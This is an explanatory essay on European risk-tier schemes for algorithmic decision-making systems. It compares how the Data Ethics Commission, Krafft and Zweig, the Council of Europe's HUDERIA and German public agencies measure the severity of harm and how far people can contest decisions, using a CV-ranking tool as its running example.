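# Risk tiers for algorithmic systems in Europe, set by severity of harm and by how far people can contest the decision

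## What risk tiers are and what they decide

A risk tier is a category, in a law or a policy proposal, that groups software by the harm it could do and sets the duties of the people who build and use it. In the lowest tier, they usually have no special duties. In higher tiers, they may have to publish information about the software, open it to inspectors or get a licence before using it. In the highest tier, the law forbids its use. German advisers and EU lawmakers have drawn up several such schemes since 2019, focusing much of their attention on software that helps decide things about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview.

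### Software that scores and sorts people

An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people or cases, and so makes or informs a decision about them. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (Krafft, Zweig and König, 2020) describes the core operation as taking information about a person and turning it, by clearly defined instructions, into a single number. *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig, 2019), a report for the German consumer federation, gives two everyday examples. A car insurer classifies drivers by placing each in one of 39 no-claims classes, numbered 1 to 39. The credit bureau Schufa scores people on creditworthiness, and because in principle everyone can receive a different number, a lender can rank people by it.

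Experts can write the rules by hand, for instance as a decision tree. In machine learning, a program derives them from records of past cases. An online shop, for example, has records of what its customers looked at, bought and sent back, and a learning program searches them for traits associated with buying. A second, much simpler program then applies the rules to new customers. Krafft and Zweig think that in most cases somebody needs to check the learning procedure and the rules it produced. They give the example of a test for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, which the Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs trained on native English speakers with one particular dialect. The patients among them struggled to find words, so the software linked short pauses with the disease. It later flagged people who paused only because they were less fluent in English.

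An ADM system does not have to use artificial intelligence. The Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that advised the German government, treated AI as one of many kinds of algorithmic system. It also divided decisions into three types by how much the software leaves to a human. In an algorithm-based decision, a human decides using information the software has calculated. In an algorithm-driven decision, a human still decides, but the software's output narrows their real options. An algorithm-determined decision takes effect with no human involved in the individual case.

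### Why lawmakers sort systems

The usual argument for tiers, made by Krafft and Zweig, is that watching every ADM system equally closely would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit and would hold back innovation. If an online shop's software wrongly concludes that a customer likes loudly patterned outfits, she sees a few unsuitable suggestions and shops somewhere else. Demanding the checks that suit medicine or flight safety from that shop would tie up staff in the firm and the state for almost no gain. Krafft and colleagues add that regulation that ignores the differences between uses can also be too weak. A rule mild enough for the clothes shop would do little about software that helps to diagnose cancer. They presume that society wants effective control at the lowest possible cost, and tiers direct supervisors' effort to where mistakes do the most damage.

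That presumption is easy to accept, but it doesn't settle who bears the consequences when a system is put in the wrong tier. Providers and supervisors do needless paperwork when a tier is too strict, while a tier that is too lax harms the people the system misjudges, who usually had no say in how it was classified.

The EU's legislators reasoned in much the same way in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In the passage on the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, they wrote that rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". The costs in that argument have since proved real. In the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, legislators conceded that compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected. They blamed late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, so the admission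 is stronger evidence against the Act's timetable than against sorting systems by risk.

A risk tier has to attach to a use, or to a system together with its setting. Krafft and Zweig's examples suggest that sorting by technique, with strict rules for complex learning systems and mild ones for simple decision trees, would be a poor idea. The same recommendation software can pick advertisements for clothes or for medical services, and suggesting an untested treatment can do serious harm to a vulnerable person. Sometimes even the data stay the same and only the audience changes. An adult who dislikes the next video on YouTube can click it away, but a toddler whose parents have left autoplay running cannot. The Data Ethics Commission also concluded that tiers should depend on use and setting, and it wanted assessors to consider everything from the training data to the people involved in running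 the system.

A system's tier determines which duties and restrictions apply to it. Under the Data Ethics Commission's proposal, operators of systems with negligible potential for harm would face only ordinary product rules. With some potential for harm, they would have to publish a risk assessment and tell people that they are using an algorithmic system. Regular or significant potential for harm could justify requiring a licence before use. With serious potential for harm, supervisors might also get a live connection to the running system. An untenable potential for harm would lead to a partial or complete ban.

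None of this settles an individual case. A person whom a licensed system has turned down benefits only if the duties in that tier include something she can use, such as an explanation or a way to have her case reconsidered.

### Two questions behind a tier

Every scheme uses some measure of how bad a wrong decision would be. This covers the loss to the person concerned and, in most schemes, damage to groups or to society that no single person would notice. The schemes differ in how they treat what the affected person can do about the decision.

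In 2019, Krafft and Zweig proposed classifying each system by two equally important measures, its potential for damage and how easily someone can get a second evaluation after a misjudgement. They combined the two in a matrix with five classes. In their later article with König, the second measure became the scope for "agency loss", a term from economics for the gap between how a system behaves and how it would behave if it met the legitimate expectations of the people it judges. This measure is broader because it covers whether people can see what the system does as well as whether they can escape its decisions.

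The Data Ethics Commission kept to the classical pair of severity and likelihood. It treats reversibility as one of several influences on likelihood, which is odd, because a decision is no more likely to be wrong when nobody can undo it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) sets out a different approach by the lawyer Ferdinand Müller and the computer scientists Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner. They separated risks that come from the technology, such as biased training data, from risks that come from its use, such as the lack of any escape. The AI Act works mainly from a list of uses.

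Severity and contestability are rated separately because a single scale would not show what an organisation could change. There is some case for a single scale, since a harm that a person can quickly undo is a smaller harm. But a tax office cannot make a wrong tax bill trivial, while it can give people a workable way to object. Müller and colleagues defend their own matrix on similar grounds, saying that it points users to practical measures as well as to a colour on a chart.

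Errors will happen under any scheme. Krafft and colleagues point out that human decision-makers also make wrong decisions, and that the important thing is how well avoidable errors are minimised.

### Avoiding, overriding and challenging

"What can be done about it" can mean that a person avoids the system, that an official or employee overrides its output, or that the person challenges the result. Discussions of automated decision-making (ADM) systems often do not distinguish between these.

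Avoiding a system means declining to use it or switching to another provider. Someone who distrusts a dating app can delete it. When Krafft and Zweig wrote, drivers who did not want an insurer's software to monitor their driving could still choose a conventional policy. A defendant cannot opt out when a court uses software to calculate the risk of reoffending, and the same holds for many systems that the state runs. Avoidance leaves the bad decision in place, and it helps other people only through the provider's fear of losing customers. That pressure depends on real competition and on customers being able to tell from the results that the system serves them badly.

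Overriding happens inside the organisation that uses the system. Krafft and colleagues describe software that searches scans for breast cancer and finds more of the true cases than humans do, but also raises markedly more false alarms. Human experts therefore check at least the positive results. The patient doesn't have to request this check and may never hear of it. Its value depends on how free the checker is to reject the system's output. This is why the Data Ethics Commission's category of algorithm-driven decisions matters. It covers decisions that a human formally makes but that the system's output largely determines. Krafft and Zweig expected people who work with such systems to follow their output more and more.

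Contestability is how far the person affected by a decision can challenge it and have somebody re-examine and correct it. The affected person starts the challenge after the decision has been made. Krafft and Zweig's example is German income tax, where some federal states had already automated the check of employees' annual tax returns. Taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office, but they can object and have a human official assess the case again. To do so, they have to know that there was a decision and know enough about it to dispute it, so the Data Ethics Commission wanted those affected to receive enough information to exercise their rights.

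People may be able to challenge a decision, avoid the system or have a human override the result, and any of these can exist without the others. The taxpayer can challenge a decision but cannot avoid the system, while the shopper has nobody to appeal to but can simply go elsewhere. A bank's loan officer may have full power to override a credit score, but that doesn't help a rejected customer who has no way to make the officer look again. Krafft and Zweig put switching provider and lodging an objection on the same scale, because both lead to a second evaluation. The 2020 article includes the ability to switch and the presence of a human check among the factors that determine the scope for agency loss, but it doesn't list an objection by the person concerned separately. Two systems could therefore be placed at the same point for different reasons and need different remedies.

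### A tool that ranks job applicants

The example used throughout is an employer that receives more CVs for a post than its recruiters can read closely. A software tool scores each CV on how well it matches the post and ranks the applicants from highest to lowest score. The recruiters start at the top of the list and invite some of the applicants there.

Tools that pre-select job applications are common enough that the Weizenbaum Institute includes them, alongside credit checks, in its opening list of uses. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, and its employment category includes freelancers, platform workers and the self-employed. An applicant may therefore be a graphic designer bidding for a three-week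 contract.

The applicants have the most at stake. None of them has a right to the job, as Krafft and colleagues note in discussing recruitment software, but each can legitimately expect that the tool will not mark them down for their sex or ethnic origin. The tool also affects the recruiters, who now work from a list they did not draw up, and any colleagues who used to do the first sift by hand. The employer saves time, but loses out if recruiters miss good candidates ranked near the bottom.

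### Names and dates

- 22 January 2019: Krafft and Zweig's report for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the German consumer federation.
- 23 October 2019: final report of the Data Ethics Commission, which the German government had set up in July 2018. The date comes from BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release by the federal data protection commissioner.
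- 2021: the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- Spring 2024: adoption of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.
- July 2026: the first formal amendment of the Act, in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for listed high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

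The German proposals were designed around software like the CV tool, which has one use and scores one person at a time. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and ranking CVs may be one of hundreds of uses people find for it. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, so it may make a series of small choices without any obvious point at which it makes a decision about someone. Can tiers built for single decisions about people fit models and agents that do many things?

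## Measuring how severe the harm could be

If a CV tool wrongly ranks a good applicant near the bottom, she loses a chance at one job. To rate the severity of that loss, an assessor has to decide which of her interests count, how badly the mistake affects her, how many other people it affects, and whether it causes harm beyond those people. How often the tool makes the mistake is a separate matter, and the people who design risk tiers disagree about whether it should affect the tier at all.

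### Which interests count, and how much

The German labour ministry runs the Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services, a group of public agencies that includes the Federal Employment Agency and the statutory pension insurer. The network's *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* adapt Krafft and Zweig's matrix for the agencies' own software. The agencies wrote the guidelines as a voluntary commitment while the AI Act was still a draft.

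An agency that follows this method first works out whom a wrong decision could affect, including claimants, its own staff, companies and associations. It then asks what they could lose. Fundamental rights matter most, such as free choice of occupation, physical integrity, data privacy and equal treatment, but ordinary legal claims, such as a claim to a benefit, also count. For the CV tool, equal treatment and free choice of occupation are the rights most obviously at stake.

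A list like this identifies kinds of harm without ranking them. The Data Ethics Commission wanted assessors to consider how significant the affected right is, which helps at the extremes. For example, the legal scholars Malgieri and Santos (2025) point out in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that the European Court of Human Rights has described the right to life and the ban on torture as the "most fundamental provisions" of its Convention. Most software that scores people threatens neither. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a leaked medical file is worse than a lost training place.

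The next component is intensity, which the Network splits into the objective size of the loss and what the loss means to the particular person. Size can be a sum of money, or the importance of something without a price, such as a place in a rehabilitation programme. What the loss means to the person depends on how much she relied on what she lost and on her other circumstances. A rejected CV is a nuisance to someone with three other offers, but it may be a disaster for someone whose unemployment benefit is about to run out. This distinction is sensible, but it makes it hard to set a tier in advance, because the employer doesn't know which of those people will apply.

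### Whether small harms add up

Every scheme here considers how many people a system could affect. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 proposal that builds on Krafft and Zweig's matrix, gives the fair assessment of job applications as an example of a use that can affect many people.

The number of people harmed can mislead on its own, though. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also has assessors consider exposure, meaning the share of a group that a system harms. People on low incomes, for example, may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Five hundred wrong refusals scattered across a large city are harmful, but the same number causes a different kind of harm if those refused make up most of one small minority.

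Small harms can also accumulate across systems. Council of Europe assessors are supposed to ask whether a system adds to the effects of others that do similar work. Suppose a CV tool marks applicants down for career gaps. If one employer uses it, a parent returning to work loses one interview. If most employers in her trade use it, she may get none. Assessing each employer separately would miss this, because each one's use of the tool does her only a little harm.

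Adding up harms across people implies that enough bad clothing recommendations could outweigh one death from a wrong treatment, which few people would accept. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the factors account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. It doesn't say how much slight harm equals a grave harm, and it is hard to see what such a rate could be based on.

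### Harm that no single person notices

Some harm has no individual victim who could complain. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the example of personalised selection of political news, which could change how a society argues and votes even if no reader suffers a perceptible loss. The Data Ethics Commission made the related point that overall harm to society can go well beyond the sum of individual harms.

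The Network asks its members about elections, public debate, employee representation, the basic relationship between employers and employees, the rule of law, the welfare state and the environment. The first item on its list is a loss of trust in the accuracy of official information. In another of its examples, a chatbot that only rephrases information from a government website counts as much less serious than a system that decides on benefits. That is surely right for the individual user, but a chatbot that regularly gives wrong answers could cause the same loss of trust that the Network lists first.

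Assessors have the most freedom on this component. Depending on how cautious they are, they could find a remote threat to democracy in almost all government software or in none of it. Leaving the component out would be worse, because severity would then cover only harms that someone can name.

### Benefit payments: a worked example

The Network illustrates severity for individuals with an AI system used to pay benefits. The system is more critical if a decision concerns €1,000 rather than €100, if it affects 500 people rather than 50, and if the recipients tend to be poorer. It is also more critical if the benefit secures a subsistence income for the recipient or family members.

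The agencies don't multiply the first two factors, the number of people affected and the amount each person loses, although that would be the simplest way to combine them. The total would be €50,000 whether 500 people lost €100 each or 50 people lost €1,000 each. The agencies are right not to rely on such totals, because a smaller loss can do more harm. A family living on subsistence benefits may run out of food over a missing €100, while a claimant with savings can wait for a late €1,000 and be no more than irritated.

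Without a total, however, the factors can rank only some cases against each other. If the amount, the number of people and whether the benefit secures subsistence each have two possible values, there are eight cases and 28 pairs of cases. In 19 pairs, one case is worse in at least one respect and better in none, so it ranks as more severe. In the other nine, each case is worse than the other in some respect, so an assessor has to use judgement. An example is comparing €1,000 of an ordinary benefit with €100 of a subsistence benefit, for 50 people in both cases.

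For the agencies, the main practical difficulty is reliably estimating whom a wrong decision would affect and how badly. They start from a plausible worst case and, at this stage, ignore how likely it is. If a system can go wrong in very different ways, they recommend working through several scenarios. For a benefits system, one scenario might be that it stops subsistence payments to several hundred families just before the rent is due.

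An advantage of this rule is that a supplier cannot get its product into a lower tier by promising, before anyone has seen it in operation, that errors will be rare. The drawback is that a careful supplier gets no credit on this axis for making errors rarer.

The rule still relies partly on probability. Somebody has to decide which worst cases are plausible, which means judging their likelihood against a single cut-off. The headcount also depends on probability, through the error rate. A system that handles 10,000 claims wrongs 500 people if its error rate is 5%, and 50 if it is 0.5%. The difference between the Network's two figures could therefore come entirely from a difference in accuracy.

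### The dispute over probability

The Data Ethics Commission explicitly included likelihood in its measure, alongside severity. It said likelihood depends partly on the software's role in the decision and on how complex the decision is. The AI Act's legislators also started from these two classical components of risk. Malgieri and Santos note that Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

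The AI Ethics Impact Group argued that multiplying damage by probability is not enough to measure the intensity of potential harm. In its view, this would equate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm, where the harm is very likely but trivial, with the risk of a nuclear accident, where it is very unlikely but catastrophic.

If a walker has a 90% chance of getting soaked, and getting soaked would cost her €10 in dry cleaning, her expected loss is €9. A one in ten billion chance of an accident costing €90 billion would also give an expected loss of €9. Anyone who ranks risks by expected loss has to treat the two as equal.

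Someone who defends multiplying probability by severity could reply that the expected loss from a nuclear accident is in fact far higher than from a wet coat, so the method would rank them correctly. That may often be true.

The group's better argument is that averages are a poor measure of catastrophes. An average is a fair guide when losses are small and recur, since good and bad years even out. But some losses are so large that they threaten a society's ability to act at all, and no later year can make up for them.

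The umbrella example counts against ranking systems only by the product of severity and likelihood, but it doesn't show that likelihood is irrelevant. If two benefits systems share the same worst case, but one errs in one claim in ten and the other in one in ten thousand, a supervisor with one inspector should send her to the first. The Data Ethics Commission called for an investigation of both factors without prescribing multiplication, so the two bodies are closer than the example suggests. A reasonable compromise would be to set the tier by severity and use measured error rates, once they exist, to decide how closely to watch each system within that tier.

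### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

The Data Ethics Commission drew its scheme as a pyramid, with harmless applications at the base and banned ones at the top. The measures build up from level to level, and most of them are options for the legislator.

| Level | Potential for harm | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; the general quality requirements for products still apply |
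| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, labelling, disclosure to supervisors, audits and other checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, tighter oversight and transparency, possibly including a live interface for supervisors |
| 5 | Untenable | Partial or complete ban |

The largest step is from level 1 to level 2, where specific regulation begins. From level 2 up, an operator's risk assessment would have to cover dangers to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment. It would also have to cover data quality and the model's accuracy, including error rates for particular groups. An assessment of the CV tool could show that it misjudges older applicants more often than younger ones.

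At level 4, operators might have to publish the factors used in a calculation, their relative weights, and information about the data and the decision-making model. If the state runs such a system, the commission suggested considering unconditional rights of access to information, so that people it doesn't affect individually could examine it too.

Under the wording of level 3, "regular" harm is enough, apparently even if each instance is modest, because likelihood counts as well as severity. The commission thought that both could vary depending on whether the state or a private firm runs the system, and on the firm's market power. A CV tool might therefore deserve a higher level at the only large employer in a region than at one of fifty.

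Words such as "some", "significant" and "serious" aren't enough to sort systems into tiers. The commission recommended that the legislator develop a single, criteria-based scheme for assessing all algorithmic systems, and the pyramid depends heavily on the quality of that scheme.

### The Council of Europe's four variables

HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. It is guidance without legal force, and public bodies and companies can adopt all of it or only parts. Its users rate each possible harm on four variables:

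- Scale is how serious the harm would be, including for those it would hit hardest.
- Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long.
- Reversibility is how far anyone could restore those people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The first three together make up severity, so the Council of Europe avoids the Data Ethics Commission's odd placing of reversibility under likelihood.

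Reversing a decision may not reverse the harm it caused. Whether the decision can be reversed belongs under dependence, the second axis of the German matrix. An office can correct a wrongly refused housing benefit in ten minutes, but that won't return the flat the claimant lost in the meantime. The Council of Europe adds that the effort needed to recover depends on a person's age, social position and circumstances.

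Users rate the variables separately for each harm and each affected group. They then choose how to combine the ratings, subject to domestic law, and can use a formula, a matrix or qualitative rules. This lets a small town council and a national tax authority each use a method they can manage. However, two careful teams could give the same system different risk levels without either making a mistake. This is tolerable in voluntary guidance but would be much less so in a law that based licensing decisions on the result.

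Unlike with a pure severity scale, users of the method first consider whether the system should exist at all, given its benefits, its risks and the alternatives. Before any detailed assessment, they consider whether existing processes would solve the problem better and how much the AI adds to the existing risk. An employer might conclude that a clearer job advertisement would bring in fewer unsuitable CVs and make the ranking tool unnecessary.

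### Can anyone grade a fundamental right?

All these schemes use a method from product safety, where an engineer can estimate how often a heater will catch fire and how badly it will burn someone. Many lawyers doubt that the method works for rights. Malgieri and Santos describe what they call a rights-based view, in which an organisation either respects a right or violates it, and a court can find a violation without proof of harm. They cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt as a defender of this view.

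Assessors can put figures on lost wages and, to some extent, on injuries. They have much more trouble measuring lost privacy or a reporter's reluctance to publish, and may therefore treat these harms as minor. Malgieri and Santos share this concern, and also complain that many existing methods explain severity through words like "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are just synonyms.

Another worry is who makes the judgement. With a power station, experts can estimate the chance of an accident and politicians can then decide whether to accept it. That division was never perfectly clean, but it largely breaks down with rights, because anyone who rates a loss of equality as "medium" has already taken a view on how much equality matters. Because the rating looks technical, this political choice may not get the debate it normally would.

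Judges routinely grade how severe an intrusion on rights is. Malgieri and Santos distinguish a violation, which either occurs or doesn't, from an interference, which comes in degrees. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life. Filming her there is worse, filming her through her living-room window is worse still, and filming her in the toilet is among the most severe interferences. Only some of these would be violations, but nearly everyone would rank them in the same order.

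The EU's Court of Justice weighs the seriousness of an intrusion when it applies proportionality, the test of whether the intrusion is justified by its purpose. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that retaining traffic and location data was such a serious interference that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it said the assessment involves "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public interest is important enough to match.

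These cases undercut the claim that rights allow no degrees, but they give less support to risk tiers than it might seem. A judge hears both sides on a particular measure and weighs the intrusion against its stated purpose. Whoever assigns a tier has to rate a whole class of systems in advance, often without hearing from the people affected, and the severity rating leaves out the purpose. Because judges compare an interference with its justification, they don't usually have to decide whether an intrusion on privacy is bigger than an unrelated intrusion on free speech. A common scale for all systems requires that comparison.

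Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, two scholars of law and regulation, propose a different approach. As Malgieri and Santos interpret them, a risk to a right is the uncertainty about whether a court would find a violation, and the sensible response is precaution. This allows risks to rights to be assessed without assigning a value to anyone's dignity. Malgieri and Santos object that it gives assessors few criteria beyond how close a case is to a clear violation, and people will disagree about which violations are clear.

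Under their own proposal, assessors consider three factors. They look at which legal rules a system might break, and how lasting, widespread and reversible the breach would be. They find out how serious the breach seems to individuals, groups and society. Then they examine the practical consequences for people's lives. Each factor is rated low, medium or high, and a human weighs them together, without a formula.

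The second part could go wrong with a tool like the CV ranker, because applicants who never learn that it marked them down can't report how serious the breach seemed to them. Assessors would need to describe the problem to people and ask how serious they think it is. Such rough ratings are probably good enough for setting a tier, which only determines how much scrutiny a system gets, but not for judging whether the system is lawful. An employer whose tool takes one point off every woman's score might report a small average effect, but it would still be treating women worse because they are women.

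## Measuring how far people can avoid, check or reverse a decision

Suppose two employers use the same CV tool, and it makes the same mistake about the same applicant. One employer lets her ask a recruiter to reread her CV, while the other never answers her email. The harm is equally severe in both cases because the lost job is worth the same to her, but the German matrix distinguishes them with its second axis. The matrix's designers have defined that axis in several ways since 2019, and the definitions sometimes place the same system differently.

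### From a second opinion to dependence

Krafft and Zweig first considered how easily someone who has been misjudged can get a second evaluation. Ideally, they thought, firms that offer similar services would use different systems, so that a consumer misjudged by one system could turn to another. Nearly all online shops already calculate their own recommendations, so a customer can compare one shop's suggestions with another's. But having many firms isn't enough, because they may share a system. If ten lenders buy their scores from the same credit bureau, a borrower who applies to all ten still gets only one evaluation.

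When one body has a monopoly on the decision, a human can provide the second evaluation, and Krafft and Zweig thought a human should do so in important cases. Their extreme example was the citizen score that China planned to introduce from 2020. As they described it, the state would rate everyone's behaviour, and people could not use a rival score or have their own re-evaluated.

In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, which included Krafft, called the axis "dependence on the decision" and divided it into three factors:

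- Control is how far a human acts on the output before it takes effect. A shopper decides whether to buy what the software recommends, while an automatic emergency shutdown at a nuclear power station happens without anyone in between.
- Switchability is how easily people can move to another system or avoid algorithmic decisions altogether. It is lowest where opting out has serious social costs, as in health care or finance.
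- Redress is whether people can challenge or correct a decision, and how long it takes to deal with their request properly.

The main improvement over the 2019 version is that a human check counts even if nobody complains. But the group doesn't specify who has control. The shopper controls a decision about herself, while in a benefits office an official controls the decision and the claimant bears the consequences. Redress also overlaps with severity because, as the group notes, serious harm to one person takes more time and effort to put right than many small harms.

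### Agency loss

In an article published online in October 2020 and in print in 2022, Krafft and colleagues rebuilt the axis on the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal relies on an agent to do something for her. For example, a client might hire a lawyer who charges by the hour. She wants a quick settlement, but he earns more from a long case, and she can't tell whether his extra letters are necessary. Agency loss is how far the agent falls short of the principal's legitimate expectations. It arises because their interests differ and the agent knows more than the principal does.

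Krafft and colleagues treat people such as job applicants screened by a CV tool as "external principals", who have delegated nothing but still have legitimate expectations. This category deals with cases where the principal-agent analogy can seem strained, since the applicant never hired the tool. The agent, strictly speaking, is the software together with the people who commission, design and run it. The conflict of interest can be unintentional, because a system can learn a bias that its developers never noticed.

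Four factors determine how much scope there is for agency loss:

- Real choice between systems. People have less of it when a few firms dominate, and may have none when the state runs the system.
- Whether people can judge the output themselves. A customer knows whether she likes the jacket that a shop's software chose for her. A search engine's users can't tell whether it favours its owner's products, because they don't know what unbiased results would look like over many searches.
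- Unpredictability. A sufficiently complex system can learn in ways that nobody intended or foresaw.
- Full automation. It gives the system authority over the outcome and removes human re-evaluation as a last safeguard.

Krafft and colleagues use "scope" instead of probability because the exact probabilities may be unknown. They think this uncertainty can itself justify stricter rules, which makes sense for new software with no track record.

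However, this definition changes what the axis measures. Ease of re-evaluation is about what happens after a mistake, while scope for agency loss is mostly about how easily a system can go wrong without the people it judges noticing or being able to leave. A tax office that introduced an excellent objection procedure would clearly improve its position on the 2019 axis but barely move on the 2020 one, because none of the four factors is about objections. If it instead replaced an opaque learning system with a short list of published rules, it would clearly improve on the 2020 axis and barely move on the 2019 one.

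The earlier version is better on this point for a scheme meant to reflect contestability. The later version's attention to what people can see also matters, because people who can't tell that a system has misjudged them won't seek a second opinion. Krafft and colleagues also doubt that individuals can do much to hold these systems to account, because most people lack the time and expertise, and operators can have valid reasons for secrecy, such as preventing people from gaming the system. They conclude that institutions will have to do most of the oversight.

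### The questions German agencies answer

The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services turned the axis of how far people can contest a decision into questions that agency staff can answer about their own software. The questions cover switchability, human oversight and correctability, the Network's term for something close to redress.

They assess switchability for both the agency and the public. For the agency, it depends on whether staff could decide without the system or replace it with another. For members of the public, it depends on whether they could go to another authority or get the same benefit through a channel without AI, and on how easy that channel is to use. The two answers can differ sharply, for example if an agency keeps its old paper procedure ready in case the software fails but doesn't let claimants choose it.

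In general, the less humans check the output, the greater the dependence. Full automation gets the worst rating for oversight, although the Network accepts that a system can still be uncritical overall if its errors do almost no harm and are very easy to correct. If officials do check the output, the agency has to establish that they have the information, time and skills to do so, and that they still go through their own decision process. Software can discourage rubber-stamping by supplying several indicators that staff have to work with actively. The Network also has agencies consider what happens to an official who goes against the software's suggestion. This matters because an official who has to defend every such decision to her boss will probably go against the software less often.

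Correctability depends on whether people can use their remedies in practice. A right of appeal does little for claimants who don't know about it, don't realise that AI was involved, or give up because the procedure is too complicated. Correctability also depends on whether claimants can challenge the entire decision and whether the agency then re-evaluates it fully or only superficially.

The Network wants a human to review the substance of an appeal without using the AI system. Otherwise the agency might run the same software on the same file, and after waiting weeks the claimant would usually get the same rejection.

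A claimant's situation while she waits for an appeal decision also matters. Two offices might each take eight weeks to decide an appeal, but one keeps paying the benefit in the meantime while the other stops it. Both claimants have the same formal remedy, but the one whose benefit stopped may be in debt by the time she wins. The Network goes further on this point than *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a risk-assessment tool whose four questions on contestability cover how users can contest a decision, how the organisation reviews it and how transparent the process is.

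Agencies assume the worst case for each answer and then estimate the system's position on the axis. The Network gives them no formula for combining the answers.

### One check, from warning to rejection

The Network's worked example is software that checks whether online benefit applications are complete. To see what changes at each step, suppose a claimant attaches her tenancy agreement, but the software fails to recognise the scan and treats it as missing.

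1. The software warns her while she is filling in the form. She can see that the check is automatic, look at her attachments and submit the form anyway. Dependence is low, and so is the potential for harm.
2. The software also has to approve the form before she can submit it. Dependence rises slightly, because she can no longer get round the mistake. She might have to scan the agreement again until the software accepts it.
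3. The agency uses the software after she has applied, as part of its own review. Dependence rises again, because the software now has a small role in the decision. An official sees the warning, opens the file and finds the agreement, so the claimant never hears about it.
4. The software sets incomplete applications aside and automatically sends a letter requesting the missing documents, with effectively no human review. She now has to work out why the agency wants something she has already sent.
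5. The agency rejects incomplete applications, and staff are supposed to verify the software's results first but lack the time or skills to do it properly. It is worse still if an official who wants to verify a result faces serious obstacles, such as having to write a long justification to superiors.
6. The software decides on its own and sends an automatic rejection, and applying again is difficult. Dependence is now considerably higher.

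The software makes the same mistake in all six versions, and a test of its accuracy could give the same result each time. The differences come from the procedure around the software, and agencies can often change a procedure more easily than they can improve a model.

The steps also remove different protections. At step 2 the claimant can no longer ignore the software, steps 4 and 5 weaken the official's check, and step 6 removes the official and makes it hard for the claimant to try again. An agency could therefore improve step 6 by bringing back the official or by including a link in the rejection letter that lets the claimant resubmit within a minute.

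The Network uses the example only to illustrate dependence, but severity changes too. An unnecessary warning irritates her briefly, while a rejection might cost her a month's benefit. In practice, a change to a system that affects dependence or severity will often affect both.

### Why a preselection needs two checks

Unlike the application check, a ranking determines which cases anyone looks at. The Network therefore has agencies examine separately how thoroughly officials review the cases the software selected and whether anyone checks the selection itself.

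Suppose 400 people apply for a job and a CV tool ranks them. The recruiters carefully read the top 40 CVs and disagree with the tool about many of them. The tool has still made the decision for the other 360 applicants, and no recruiter has checked it, so the recruiters' disagreements make human control look stronger than it is.

The Network rates oversight highest when a human fully examines every case, and lowest when the person deciding has so little time, information or skill that she passes the results through unchecked. At the middle level, officials fully check the selected cases and make informed random checks of the rest. The employer would have no reason to buy the tool if someone still had to read all 400 CVs, so the middle level is the realistic option.

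Random checks are good at showing that a tool is faulty, but they help few of the people it has harmed. Suppose the tool ranked 360 candidates too low for anyone to read their CVs, and 20 of them are strong. If the recruiters read 36 of those CVs at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one strong candidate, which should make them suspicious of the ranking. But on average they will find only two of the 20. The other 18 benefit only if the recruiters go on to read the remaining CVs, or if the candidates can ask for a review themselves.

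### Freedom of action

Another German group arrived at a similar axis in its response to the European Commission's draft AI Act. Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and their co-authors wrote the 2021 white paper *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI. The paper uses "criticality" to mean the potential danger of a system in a particular setting. Criticality rises with the possible harm and falls with the individual's freedom of action.

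They describe that freedom through seven aspects. Four come from the Commission's draft, namely how dependent people are on the outcome, how vulnerable they are, whether the outcome is reversible and whether legal remedies are available and effective. The group added three more:

- Opt-out and configuration. This covers whether people can influence what the system does, for example by refusing the use of their data, and whether its suggestions take effect automatically or need confirmation.
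- Ability to make a real decision. An opt-out has little value to people who lack the information to use it, find it too complex or are subject to manipulation.
- Market structure. People have less freedom if one provider has a monopoly or the state makes a system compulsory.

Heesen and colleagues also distinguish between reversing a decision within the system and reversing its effects outside it. A mistaken online order is easy to reverse in both senses. If a fault in a car's safety system kills someone, the manufacturer can fix the software but can't undo the death.

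The list shows which factors developers can change. They can build in opt-outs, clear information and, to some extent, reversibility, but they don't control market structure or legal remedies. A supplier can therefore improve its CV tool's rating only partly, because the rating also depends on the employer and the law.

The list also doesn't consistently distinguish users from the people affected, which matters for the CV tool. Early in the paper, the group separates providers, users and people affected, using the example of a software maker, a doctor and a patient. But when it discusses freedom of action, it switches between users and people affected. For a smart fridge that orders milk, these are the same person. In hiring, the user is the recruiter, and her freedom to switch the tool off doesn't help the applicant, who has no such choice.

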